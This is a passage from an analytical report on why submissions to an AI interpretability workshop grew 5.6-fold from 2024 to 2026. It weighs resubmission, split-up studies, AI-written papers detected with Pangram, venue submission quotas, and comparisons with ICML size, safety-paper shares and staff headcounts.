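| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, accepted | Yes | Yes |
| NeurIPS, rejected | Yes | – |
| TMLR, accepted | Yes | Yes |

One researcher's study has produced four submissions and three public records, and she has broken no rules. The workshop welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS. TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* forbid authors to reuse text, figures or results from another archival venue, but allow overlap with arXiv preprints and non-archival workshops.

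Resubmission inflates conference totals most. If every venue accepted 37% of its papers at random, as ACL did overall in 2026, and authors never gave up, they would submit the average paper 2.7 times. This would not affect the growth rate of submissions as long as acceptance rates held steady. If the acceptance rate fell to 25%, the average would rise to four, and submissions would eventually grow by almost half even if researchers wrote no more papers than before.

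A paper is normally submitted only once to each edition of a workshop, so counting the same paper at several venues can't explain the rise from 143 submissions to 801. A change in the eligibility rules could explain some of it. The 2024 ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop excluded papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already published or accepted, but allowed papers under review elsewhere and papers from other workshops. The 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop allowed papers accepted at ICML, which the 2024 rule would have excluded.

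Nobody has published how many of the 801 were already accepted papers. Excluding them would reduce growth from 5.6-fold to fourfold if there were 229, or 29%. That seems high, because their authors already had a place at the same conference, although presenting again to specialists would have taken very little extra work.

Authors could even have presented the same paper at two editions of the workshop, first in San Diego in December 2025 and then in Seoul after ICML accepted it.

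### One study, several papers

Authors can also split one study into several papers. A researcher who tries the same probe on five language models could write five short papers with different titles instead of one. The program chairs of ICML call these "thinly sliced contributions". Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues define the practice in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* as submitting many papers with small variations on the same theme, and they think generative AI has made it more common.

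ICML's 2026 policy required authors to treat all their own submissions to the conference as prior work. If their papers covered related topics, they had to cite and discuss each one in the others and supply anonymised copies, so that a reviewer could see how much each paper added. If authors broke these rules, the chairs could reject every paper by anyone involved, including a group leader who had put their name on an offending manuscript without knowing about the others.

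EMNLP adopted a similar policy the same year. Arase (2026), in *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing*, lists thin slicing alongside invented citations and entirely AI-generated papers, and warns that all authors on such a submission may lose the right to publish at EMNLP in both 2026 and 2027. Authors may still use AI to help with the writing.

arXiv's staff have noticed the same habit. Gault (2026), a reporter for the news site 404 Media, quotes them on a rise in "thin papers of narrow scope" and in "salami papers", an older name for slices of one study. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told him that a relatively small proportion of authors send in a large number of low-quality papers. If that is also true of interpretability, a few dozen people could noticeably raise a workshop's total.

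Slicing is harder to define at a workshop, where short papers on early results are normal. A paper on one model may be what the organisers wanted, even if its author later combines it with four others.

### The chairs' audit of their own workshop

Arditi and colleagues noticed a change before they measured anything. They read hundreds of abstracts for the 2026 edition and, despite specialising in the subject, often read an abstract three times without being able to identify its claims. Reviewers complained about having to assess papers whose authors had apparently made little effort.

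Interpretability may attract more than its share of low-effort, AI-written submissions. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) refers readers of a post on its submission rules to an essay on "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability" by the chairs of COLM, a conference on language models. One plausible reason is that a coding agent can train probes on a small public model, draw the charts and write up the result without a laboratory or a large computing budget.

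The chairs ran the workshop's submissions and reviews through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram splits a paper into passages, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text, and flags any passage with a probability above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its passages that Pangram flags.

Before reviewing began, the chairs used Pangram to flag abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated, and a second program to find references to works that don't exist. They did not reject papers on the Pangram result alone. One of the three chairs read every paper that either program flagged. They desk-rejected 59 of the 801 submissions, all for an incomprehensible abstract or egregiously fabricated citations. The 59 are therefore only the clearest cases, and the chairs say that AI-generated papers still reached the reviewers.

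The share of submissions with a single author rose from about 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The share whose first author was also first author of another submission to the same edition rose from about 6% to 19%. One person was first author of six submissions. Single-author papers and papers by repeat first authors both contained more flagged text than the average submission.

Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out for special attention, had less than a quarter of their text flagged. The amount of flagged text rose steadily from the spotlights to the other accepted papers to the rejected ones, and heavily flagged papers had a much lower acceptance rate. On average, reviewers and chairs therefore judged papers with more flagged text to be weaker.

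But many of the reviewers were using AI as well. Almost every review from 2024 read as human-written. In 2026, Pangram flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews and every passage in 17%. Among the papers and reviews that Pangram could classify with confidence, the chairs found that heavily AI-generated papers received a mean recommendation of 3.82 from AI-generated reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones.

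That gap could have arisen because the two kinds of reviewer got different papers, so the chairs looked at 24 heavily AI-generated papers that had received at least one review of each kind. On those papers, the AI-generated reviews gave scores that were 1.38 points higher on average, and also gave higher marks on all four more specific ratings. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with Emi (2025), *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, which analysed about 70,000 reviews for ICLR 2026 and found that scores rose with the amount of AI involvement in the review.

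These results weaken the case for counting acceptances instead of submissions, which assumes that reviewers remove the weak papers. If more reviewers delegate reviewing to a language model, more AI-written papers may be accepted, and acceptances would then rise for the same reason as submissions.

### How much of the increase these papers explain

By the published percentages, solo papers rose from about 13 (9% of 143 submissions) to about 192 (24% of 801). They made up about 179 of the 658 extra submissions, or 27%. Papers with more than one author rose from about 130 to about 609, a 4.7-fold increase. Excluding solo papers lengthens the doubling time only from 9.4 months to 10.5.

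Excluding every solo paper is rather strict, because a growing workshop would have received more of them anyway. If solo papers had kept their 9% share, there would have been about 60 alongside the 609 others. The surplus is therefore about 132 papers, a fifth of the increase.

Papers by repeat first authors rose from about 9 in 2024 to about 152 in 2026. Some of these are also solo papers, so subtracting both groups in full would remove those papers twice. The size of the overlap is uncertain, but growth would be lowest if the groups didn't overlap at all in 2026 and all the repeat authors' papers in 2024 were solo papers. Removing both groups would then take 344 papers from the 2026 total and 13 from the 2024 total, leaving 457 and 130. Growth would still be 3.5-fold, with a doubling time of about 13 months.

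The real figure is probably higher, since someone who submits several papers for one deadline likely wrote some of them alone. If half of the repeat authors' papers in 2026 had a single author, 533 submissions would remain, at least 4.1 times the trimmed total for 2024.

The same percentages give an idea of how much thin slicing could matter. The 152 papers by repeat first authors must have come from between 30 and 75 people, given that the most prolific submitted six. If every repeat first author had split up a single study, recombining the pieces would leave 680 to 725 papers in 2026 and about 137 in 2024, so growth would still be roughly fivefold. This estimate would miss slices that colleagues submitted under different first authors.

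| Papers counted | 2024 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 143 | 801 | 5.6-fold |
| Without the 59 desk rejections of 2026 | 143 | 742 | 5.2-fold |
| One paper per first author | about 137 | 680–725 | about 5-fold |
| Several authors only | about 130 | about 609 | 4.7-fold |
| Several authors and no repeat first author, lowest case | about 130 | about 457 | 3.5-fold |

*The desk-rejection row compares a screened total with an unscreened one, though the same screens would probably have caught few papers in 2024.*

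None of these rows is a count of serious papers, because a solo paper can be excellent and five people can submit a paper that none of them has read closely. ICLR's figures for its 2026 conference show that the number of authors is a poor filter. About 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee, so the group was weaker than average. But it also included many papers that ICLR calls excellent, and only about 15% of it was solo work, so removing solo papers would have left most of the group in the count.

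The number of papers per person can also rise without less work going into each one. Arditi and colleagues point out that coding agents can now do much of the technical work in a research project. Someone who submits three papers may therefore have run three proper sets of experiments in the time one used to take. The field would then be producing more research, but not because more people had joined it.

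The calculation also leaves AI-written papers by groups in the total. If the share of careless work among group papers rose between 2024 and 2026, the 3.5-fold figure overstates the growth in serious submissions. That figure is the lowest estimate from one way of trimming the data and should not be quoted as the minimum growth for the field. Specialists could measure this growth better by reading random samples from each edition, without knowing the year, and recording how many papers make a clear claim and support it.

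### What a detector score can show

Pangram's scores measure style, so they can't replace that reading. An author can write a careless paper without a language model, or do months of good work and have a model phrase it. Arditi and colleagues think this help is especially useful to researchers whose first language is not English. The Seoul meeting may have drawn more authors from East Asia, so part of the rise in flagged text could come from a change in who submitted.

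Pangram seems to rarely flag text that a person wrote without help. Emi, writing for the company that sells Pangram, puts the rate of such mistakes at 1 in 10,000 documents, and at 1 in 100,000 for arXiv papers that the company had not used in training. *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars (2026)*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reviews the general audits of the tool and reports that the worst error rates are also on the order of 1 in 10,000 for texts of at least 50 words. At that rate, Pangram would be expected to misclassify fewer than one of the workshop's 801 papers.

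The agreement between those figures matters because Pangram benefits when conferences conclude that they need a detector. Its chief executive, Max Spero, donated the credits that the workshop chairs used, though that gives no particular reason to doubt the trend.

A high AI-detection score is harder to interpret when people and language models have both worked on a text. The best evidence comes from an audit of the 2026 position-paper track at NeurIPS, where authors argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The track required people to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. NeurIPS (2026) reports that 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) still scored 100% on Pangram.

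A score of 100% does not mean that AI wrote every word. By default, Pangram works on passages of 250 to 350 words, and it may flag a whole passage when only part of the text came from a model. The track's chairs therefore repeated the analysis with passages of about 100 words:

| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | Default passages | 100-word passages |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% flagged | 70.5% | 62.3% |
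| At least 90% flagged | 42.7% | 12.7% |
| 100% flagged | 28.2% | 2.16% |

The share of submissions that Pangram scored as 100% AI-written fell from 28.2% to about 2% when it checked shorter passages, but shorter passages also make the detector miss more AI-written text. The chairs tested it on ten complete position papers generated by ChatGPT. With 100-word passages, none scored 100%, although seven scored at least 90%. The share of entirely AI-written papers could therefore be well above 2%. The share of submissions with at least half of their text flagged (top row) changed much less, and was above 60% with either setting.

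To test Pangram, the chairs also used AI in different ways on passages from ten papers published in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses, such as proofreading and light copy-editing, but flagged passages that a model had written from a one-sentence plan. When a model completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model wrote 20% or less of it. This suggests that AI did more than light editing on a heavily flagged paper, though ten samples can't establish how Pangram treats every kind of editing.

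The change also appears outside opinion pieces. In samples from the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, the share of papers with at least half their text flagged rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. Building a dataset takes work, and it is unlikely that more than a third of those authors stopped doing that work within a year. Many presumably still did it but began to write with AI. Heavily flagged text was therefore much better evidence of an unusual paper in 2025 than in 2026, and using it to correct a growth rate will remove too many papers from the later year.

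Desk-rejection rates also depend on how organisers use the scores. The NeurIPS chairs desk-rejected 178 position papers, 18.4% of the total, and asked for proof that another 123 had followed the policy, such as a version history of the manuscript. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop desk-rejected 7.4%. Both used the same version of Pangram, but NeurIPS was enforcing a rule about who wrote the text, while the workshop's chairs were looking for papers that made no sense or cited invented work, so the two percentages can't show which venue received more bad papers.

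Questioning authors about their papers is a more direct way to learn how much work they did. In September 2026 TMLR described an experiment in which Nihar Shah, one of its editors-in-chief, took ten submissions and invited their authors to discuss them. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their papers. All ten submissions were already heading for desk rejection, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary submissions. It does show that some people submit papers they don't understand, which measures of style can't establish.

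### Limits that will change future counts

Several venues responded in 2026 by limiting how much one person can submit. These limits will affect the counts even if researchers work as before.

In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that arXiv would limit each person to two new submissions per calendar month from 1 October, with no more than three active at any time. She calls the limit a stopgap and explains that a general limit did not matter when people could not write papers fast enough to reach it. Submissions per author are now rising sharply at open repositories. This is evidence that the papers-per-researcher term in the equation for submissions has risen, but it is not specific to interpretability.

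The limit will probably have little effect on yearly keyword counts, because it still allows 24 papers a year and few people write that many about interpretability. It applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so the astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns uploading. arXiv's total submissions rose again in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit is more likely to distort monthly counts, because someone who finishes six papers for a May deadline and uploads them all personally will now need until July to post them.

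Avasthi (2026) makes a more basic objection. Papers that arXiv rejects also use up the author's allowance, and she argues that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much volunteer moderators can handle instead of how much science people do. If she is right, a count of arXiv papers would gradually come to measure arXiv's capacity. The October total suggests that this had not happened in the first month, but a tighter limit could cause it.

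Earlier changes at arXiv may already have affected the interpretability counts. In late 2025 it stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that had not passed peer review. The Decoder notes that these were never officially an accepted type, but moderators used to admit them at their discretion. The change could noticeably reduce keyword matches for a young field with many introductory surveys. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address used to be enough. Authors who post unchecked AI output now risk a year's suspension, which CERN Courier (2026) reports is for cases with "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. These changes push the 2026 count down relative to 2025, so a slowdown between those years could be due to the rules.

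TMLR's limits are much stricter. The journal had seen its single-author papers increase 13-fold in one year, and in June 2026 it announced annual quotas that depend on the number of coauthors. Every researcher has a yearly budget, and each paper uses up part of the budget of everyone who signs it. The charge per person falls as the list of authors gets longer. The idea comes from a proposal called the harmonic quota rule, in which a paper with *k* authors costs each of them

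**1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)**

Under this rule, a solo paper uses one unit of its author's quota, and a two-author paper uses two-thirds of a unit of each author's quota. TMLR adjusted the formula so that someone who writes only solo papers can submit two a year, while someone whose papers all have nine authors can submit nine. Active reviewers and editors get double the quota.

The quotas give authors a reason to add co-authors. A researcher with three solo papers in a year can submit only two, but might be able to submit all three by sharing credit for them. ICLR's rules for 2027 allow each author at most 20 papers, and only one that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. ICLR similarly warns that senior researchers may add their names to papers they did not work on. If that becomes common, the share of solo papers at these venues will fall without any change in how people work,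 and it will no longer help much in spotting low-effort submissions.

ICLR's own data suggest that the limit of 20 will hardly affect its total, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. The restriction on papers without a qualified reviewer could matter more. Such papers were about 20% of submissions, and about 40% of them had authors who had submitted more than one, so the new rule would have restricted the people behind up to 8% of the total. Some of the excess papers may go to workshops without quotas, whose counts could then rise because of the conference limits.

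Arditi and colleagues suggest publishing the authors' names on every submission after review, including rejected ones, as ICLR already does. A workshop that did this might well receive fewer papers the next year, and the drop would have to be attributed to the new policy. But outsiders could then measure the overlap between solo and repeat authors and match rejected papers across venues.

From January 2027, TMLR will also ask some authors to take an automated interview before full review. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) says the interviews are meant to check whether authors can take responsibility for their work. If the journal chose some of the papers for interview at random and published the pass rate each year, it would have the first regular measurement of how many authors understand what they submit.

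## Comparison with machine learning as a whole and with counts of people

A rising count of papers on a subject should be compared with the growth of machine learning as a whole. If the count doubles from 100 to 200 while machine learning papers double from 10,000 to 20,000, the subject still makes up 1% of the literature. Dividing the subject's growth factor by that of the whole field gives the change in its share, here 2 ÷ 2 = 1, or no change. The division also removes the effect of anything that increases paper counts equally across machine learning, such as larger PhD programmes or faster writing with AI.

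### How fast machine learning has grown

ICML is the natural baseline for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop because it hosted the 2024 and 2026 editions. Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, lists 9,653 submissions to ICML's main track in 2024 and 12,107 in 2025. ICML's official fact sheet gives 24,661 for 2026 (ICML, 2026). Submissions rose by about a quarter in 2025 and doubled in 2026.

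These totals may count papers at different stages of the review process. ICML's 2025 total of 12,107 excludes desk-rejected papers and is 28% above the previous year's, according to an ICML email to authors quoted in a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster* (2025). The rise from the 2024 total of 9,653 would be only 25%, but the thread also gives a 2024 total of 9,473, which matches the 28%. The higher 2024 total therefore probably includes papers that ICML removed before review, and the 2026 total may too. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because a reviewer attached to the paper had used a language model after agreeing not to. Subtracting those 497 papers lowers the growth since 2025 only slightly, from 2.04-fold to 2.00-fold.

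ICML accepted about 27% of submissions in all three years, so the share of papers rejected and available to resubmit did not grow. Resubmission is therefore unlikely to explain much of the increase.

Other venues have also grown, though over different periods. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 9,467 submissions for 2020 and 21,575 for 2025. A main-track total for NeurIPS 2026 does not seem to be public. NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals that year, which it calls a significant increase, but the number of proposals doesn't show how many papers the workshops would attract.

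Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, according to figures in Boboris's announcement of the new limits. Because arXiv also covers physics, mathematics and other subjects, its total is a less precise baseline than the number of submissions to a machine learning conference.

| Baseline | Earlier count | Later count | Increase | Doubling time |
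|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, 2024 to 2025 | 9,653 | 12,107 | 1.25-fold | 3 years |
| ICML, 2025 to 2026 | 12,107 | 24,661 | 2.04-fold | 12 months |
| ICML, 2024 to 2026 | 9,653 | 24,661 | 2.55-fold | 18 months |
| NeurIPS, 2020 to 2025 | 9,467 | 21,575 | 2.28-fold | 4.2 years |
| arXiv per month, September 2024 to September 2026 | about 20,000 | 40,363 | about 2-fold | about 2 years |

ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, also a significant increase. Authors withdrew 5,042 of them, and 13,763 reached a decision. ICLR was about four-fifths the size of ICML by submissions, but comparing ICLR's decided papers with ICML's submissions would make it look little more than half as large.

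### The workshop's growth relative to ICML

Between 2024 and 2026, submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop rose 5.6-fold, while submissions to its host conference, ICML, rose 2.55-fold. The workshop's submissions therefore grew 2.2-fold relative to ICML's, from about 15 per thousand ICML submissions in 2024 to about 32 per thousand in 2026. On a logarithmic scale, growth at ICML's rate would account for 54% of the workshop's growth.

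The doubling time for workshop submissions fell from about 13 months to about six, and growth in ICML submissions also sped up at about the same time. The dates don't match closely enough to compare the two interval by interval, because ICML takes submissions once a year and the workshop's 2025 edition was at NeurIPS. Still, an acceleration across machine learning is a better explanation than a surge of interest in interpretability alone.

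The remaining factor of 2.2 has several possible causes. More machine learning researchers may have turned to interpretability, or more of those already doing similar work may have started to call it mechanistic. The workshop was also better known by 2026, and its looser rules allowed papers that ICML had already accepted. ICML had accepted 6,552 papers on all subjects.

AI-written manuscripts may also account for some of the workshop's faster growth. Dividing by ICML's growth removes the effect of AI tools only if they raised both counts by the same proportion. They probably raised the workshop's count more, since a short paper on a small model takes less work than a full conference paper. Even the lowest trimmed estimate of the workshop's growth, 3.5-fold without solo papers and repeat first authors, is 1.4 times ICML's. That comparison is biased against the workshop, because ICML's total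 still includes such papers.

A better baseline would be the combined submissions to all ICML workshops. If workshops in general became more popular with authors, part of the factor of 2.2 would not be specific to interpretability. ICML could publish this total, since many of its workshops collect papers through the same submission system.

The slower-growing series shrank relative to machine learning as a whole, as measured by ICML submissions. BlackboxNLP's submissions rose by a third between 2018 and 2025, while ICML's rose almost fivefold. NEMI, the regional meeting in Boston, grew by perhaps half in a year when ICML doubled.

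### Safety's share of conference papers

Accepted papers allow a more direct measurement of share. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet met. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes, including AI safety, and then sorted the safety papers into 17 subjects.

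| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share of accepted papers doubled between 2024 and 2026, close to the 2.2-fold rise in the workshop's size relative to ICML. This agreement is encouraging because the papers passed review at competitive conferences. But the table covers all of AI safety, so interpretability could have grown faster or slower than the rest.

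Interpretability was the largest safety subject, with 657 papers over the eight years. (The arXiv search for 2025 also found 657 papers, by coincidence.) The post's text does not include yearly counts for interpretability, but according to the post, research on adversarial robustness, which protects models against inputs designed to fool them, was larger until 2023. There were only 114 safety papers of any kind before 2023, so about nine in ten of the interpretability papers must date from 2023 or later.

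Much interpretability research is missing from the 657, because the classifier had a separate class for truthfulness, reliability and XAI. The boundary between that class and safety is fuzzy, as acknowledged in the post. The classifier uses only titles and abstracts, so if authors have learned to mention safety in their abstracts, it will assign some papers to safety that it would otherwise have put in the other class, much as relabelling raises a keyword count.

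Safety's share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%. ETO, a research project that tracks emerging technologies, analyzed a much larger body of articles in *Still a drop in the bucket*, but that analysis ends with 2023 and doesn't cover this rise. ETO also found a big jump in safety research in 2023, but from a base so small that the subject was still a tiny part of AI research.

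### From papers to people

Researchers can use author lists to count the people who published in a given year. They collect the names on that year's papers, merge different spellings of one person's name, separate people who share a name, and count each person once. Adding up the number of authors on each paper would instead count prolific people many times. In Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview*, the eight most frequent names appear on 10 to 12 papers each, for a total of 86 author credits. One of those names, Bo Li, is common enough that its 12 papers may belong to more than one person.

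A count of researchers also has to define who is active. Someone who helped with a single paper and then left is an author, but few people would call them an interpretability researcher. Requiring at least two papers excludes most of these people, but it also excludes newcomers who have had time to write only one, and a growing field has many of them.

The numbers in this table are invented. The field's output triples, and its teams become slightly larger.

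| Invented numbers | Year 1 | Year 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 200 | 600 | 3.0-fold |
| Authors per paper | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.1-fold |
| Author credits | 800 | 2,700 | 3.4-fold |
| Different authors | 500 | 1,900 | 3.8-fold |
| Authors with one paper | 350 | 1,600 | 4.6-fold |
| Authors with two or more papers | 150 | 300 | 2.0-fold |

The number of people with at least one paper nearly quadrupled, while the number with at least two only doubled. The two-paper threshold is also less reliable when AI makes writing faster, because a person who used to write one paper a year and now writes two becomes "active" without working any more.

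No one seems to have published a count of distinct authors for the workshop, but the earlier estimate, which counts one paper per first author, also gives the number of first authors. That number rose from about 137 to between 680 and 725 in two years, doubling about every 10 months, nearly as fast as submissions. Most of the extra papers therefore had a first author who appeared only once, so a few prolific people did not produce the growth by themselves.

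This is the best available evidence that more people took part in the workshop, but it can't show how many were new to the subject. A first author in 2026 might be a student writing a first paper, a language researcher who has probed models since 2017, or someone who used a coding agent to produce a paper over a weekend.

### Attendance

The 2025 workshop drew more than 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno. There is no comparable figure for 2024, so the growth in attendance is unknown. A similar number signed up for the first BlackboxNLP in 2018, although that workshop had less than a quarter as many submissions. People at a large conference can walk into any workshop that interests them, so attendance reflects curiosity about a subject and the size of the room more than the number of people researching it.

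Attendance at ICML is more useful because ICML publishes figures for several years. Total attendance was 9,095 in 2024 and 22,789 on the opening day in 2026, including 2,333 people online. This 2.5-fold increase is almost the same as the increase in submissions, which suggests that the recent growth of machine learning involved many more people as well as more papers per person.

The figures match partly because accepted papers also rose 2.5-fold, and authors generally attend to present them. Location also affects attendance, which fell to a little over 8,000 in Vancouver in 2025 although ICML had accepted a quarter more papers. The 2026 conference sold out in person for the first time, so demand was higher than the attendance figure.

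Over the longer period from 2019 to 2024, ICML's submissions rose 2.8-fold, but its attendance rose by only 40%. Estimating attendance growth from submissions would have greatly overstated it.

### Headcounts

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, tried to count people directly. He listed organisations that work on technical AI safety and estimated the full-time equivalent staff at each from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. He called the final number for each organisation "an intuitive guess". His total was about 600 people in September 2025, up from about 300 in a similar exercise in 2022. An exponential curve fitted to the years since 2010 gives growth of 21% a year.

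The doubling since 2022 is partly due to McAleese adding organisations that the earlier count missed, including some that already existed in 2022. The organisations on his revised list that were active in 2022 have about 390 staff in total. Under a consistent method, the number rose by a little more than half in three years.

That method errs in the other direction, making growth look slower than it was, because it inflates the early totals. McAleese gave every organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear in the series from 2010. When a reader objected that the total for 2015 was too high, he agreed.

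The interpretability entries show how much this can distort the figures for a small subject. McAleese lists ten interpretability organisations with 122 staff in total, the largest being Anthropic with 40 and the start-up Goodfire with 29. Six of the ten were founded in 2024 and none in 2025. His method therefore gives 65 people in 2023 and 122 in both 2024 and 2025, although workshop submissions more than doubled in 2025. The lack of growth in 2025 results from the method and is not evidence about hiring.

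The number of people is more informative than its trend. Even if all 122 specialists had been first authors at the 2026 workshop, they would have made up fewer than one in five of its first authors. The true number of specialists is higher, because the list puts Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers in another category and leaves out most university groups. But a large majority of the workshop's papers must still have come from people outside the organisations that specialise in interpretability.

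| Measure of people | Period | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First authors at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop | 2024 to 2026 | about 5-fold | 10 months |
| ICML attendance | 2024 to 2026 | 2.5-fold | 18 months |
| Technical AI safety staff, McAleese's two estimates | 2022 to 2025 | 2-fold | 3 years |
| Technical AI safety staff, revised list only | 2022 to 2025 | 1.6-fold | 4.6 years |

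The headcounts grew far more slowly than any of the recent paper counts. Some of the difference arises because the headcounts end before the surge of 2026, but more of it probably comes from which researchers they include. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* looked for links between safety papers and known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available, 150 (16%) had one. The search missed around a tenth of affiliations, far too few to change the result. The organisations publish more every year, but most of the growth comes from researchers elsewhere, whom a headcount of organisations leaves out.

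The two kinds of evidence are compatible because a group of a few hundred specialists can grow by a fifth or a quarter each year while a much larger number of students and general machine learning researchers write a paper or two on the subject. Which rate measures the field's growth depends on whether these occasional contributors count as part of it.

### Training programmes

Applications to training programmes would show how many people want to enter the field before they have written any papers. No yearly count of applicants for interpretability places seems to be public. Cohort sizes are a poor substitute because a programme can take only as many people as its mentors can supervise, however many apply. Cohorts can also cover several subjects. The *Winter 2024* cohort at MATS, for example, had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, and mechanistic interpretability was only one of their subjects.

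Applicant counts over time would share some of the faults of paper counts. One person may apply to five programmes, or to the same one every year, and AI makes applications quicker to write, as it does papers.

### The delay between joining and publishing

People enter a field months before their papers appear. If this delay is constant, a paper count gives the right growth rate but describes an earlier state of the field. For instance, if the number of researchers doubles every year and papers take a year to appear, today's count reflects a field half the present size. Papers also keep appearing for a while after the people who wrote them leave the field.

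The six interpretability organisations founded in 2024 loosely fit this pattern. Their staff would have begun to publish in 2025 and 2026, when the counts rose fastest, but they are too few to have caused much of the rise.

AI tools complicate the calculation by shortening the delay between starting a study and publishing it. Suppose researchers begin 100 studies a year, spread evenly, and each takes 12 months to become a paper. If that delay falls gradually to six months over one year, 150 papers appear that year, because studies begun over 18 months are all published within 12. The next year the count returns to 100, although researchers began studies at the same rate throughout.

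If researchers use the time they save to begin more studies, the increase in paper counts lasts. Someone who finishes two papers a year instead of one doubles their contribution to every later count. But the growth rate rises only while people are adopting the tools. Once everyone uses them, further growth requires more people or better tools.

The doubling of ICML submissions between 2025 and 2026 may partly reflect a one-off change in how quickly people write. If growth returns to about a quarter a year in 2027, that explanation will look more likely, and the workshop's latest doubling time of six months would also be a poor basis for forecasts.

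Workshop organisers could track the number of researchers separately from the number of papers by asking on the submission form what year each author began interpretability research and what share of their working time they now spend on it.
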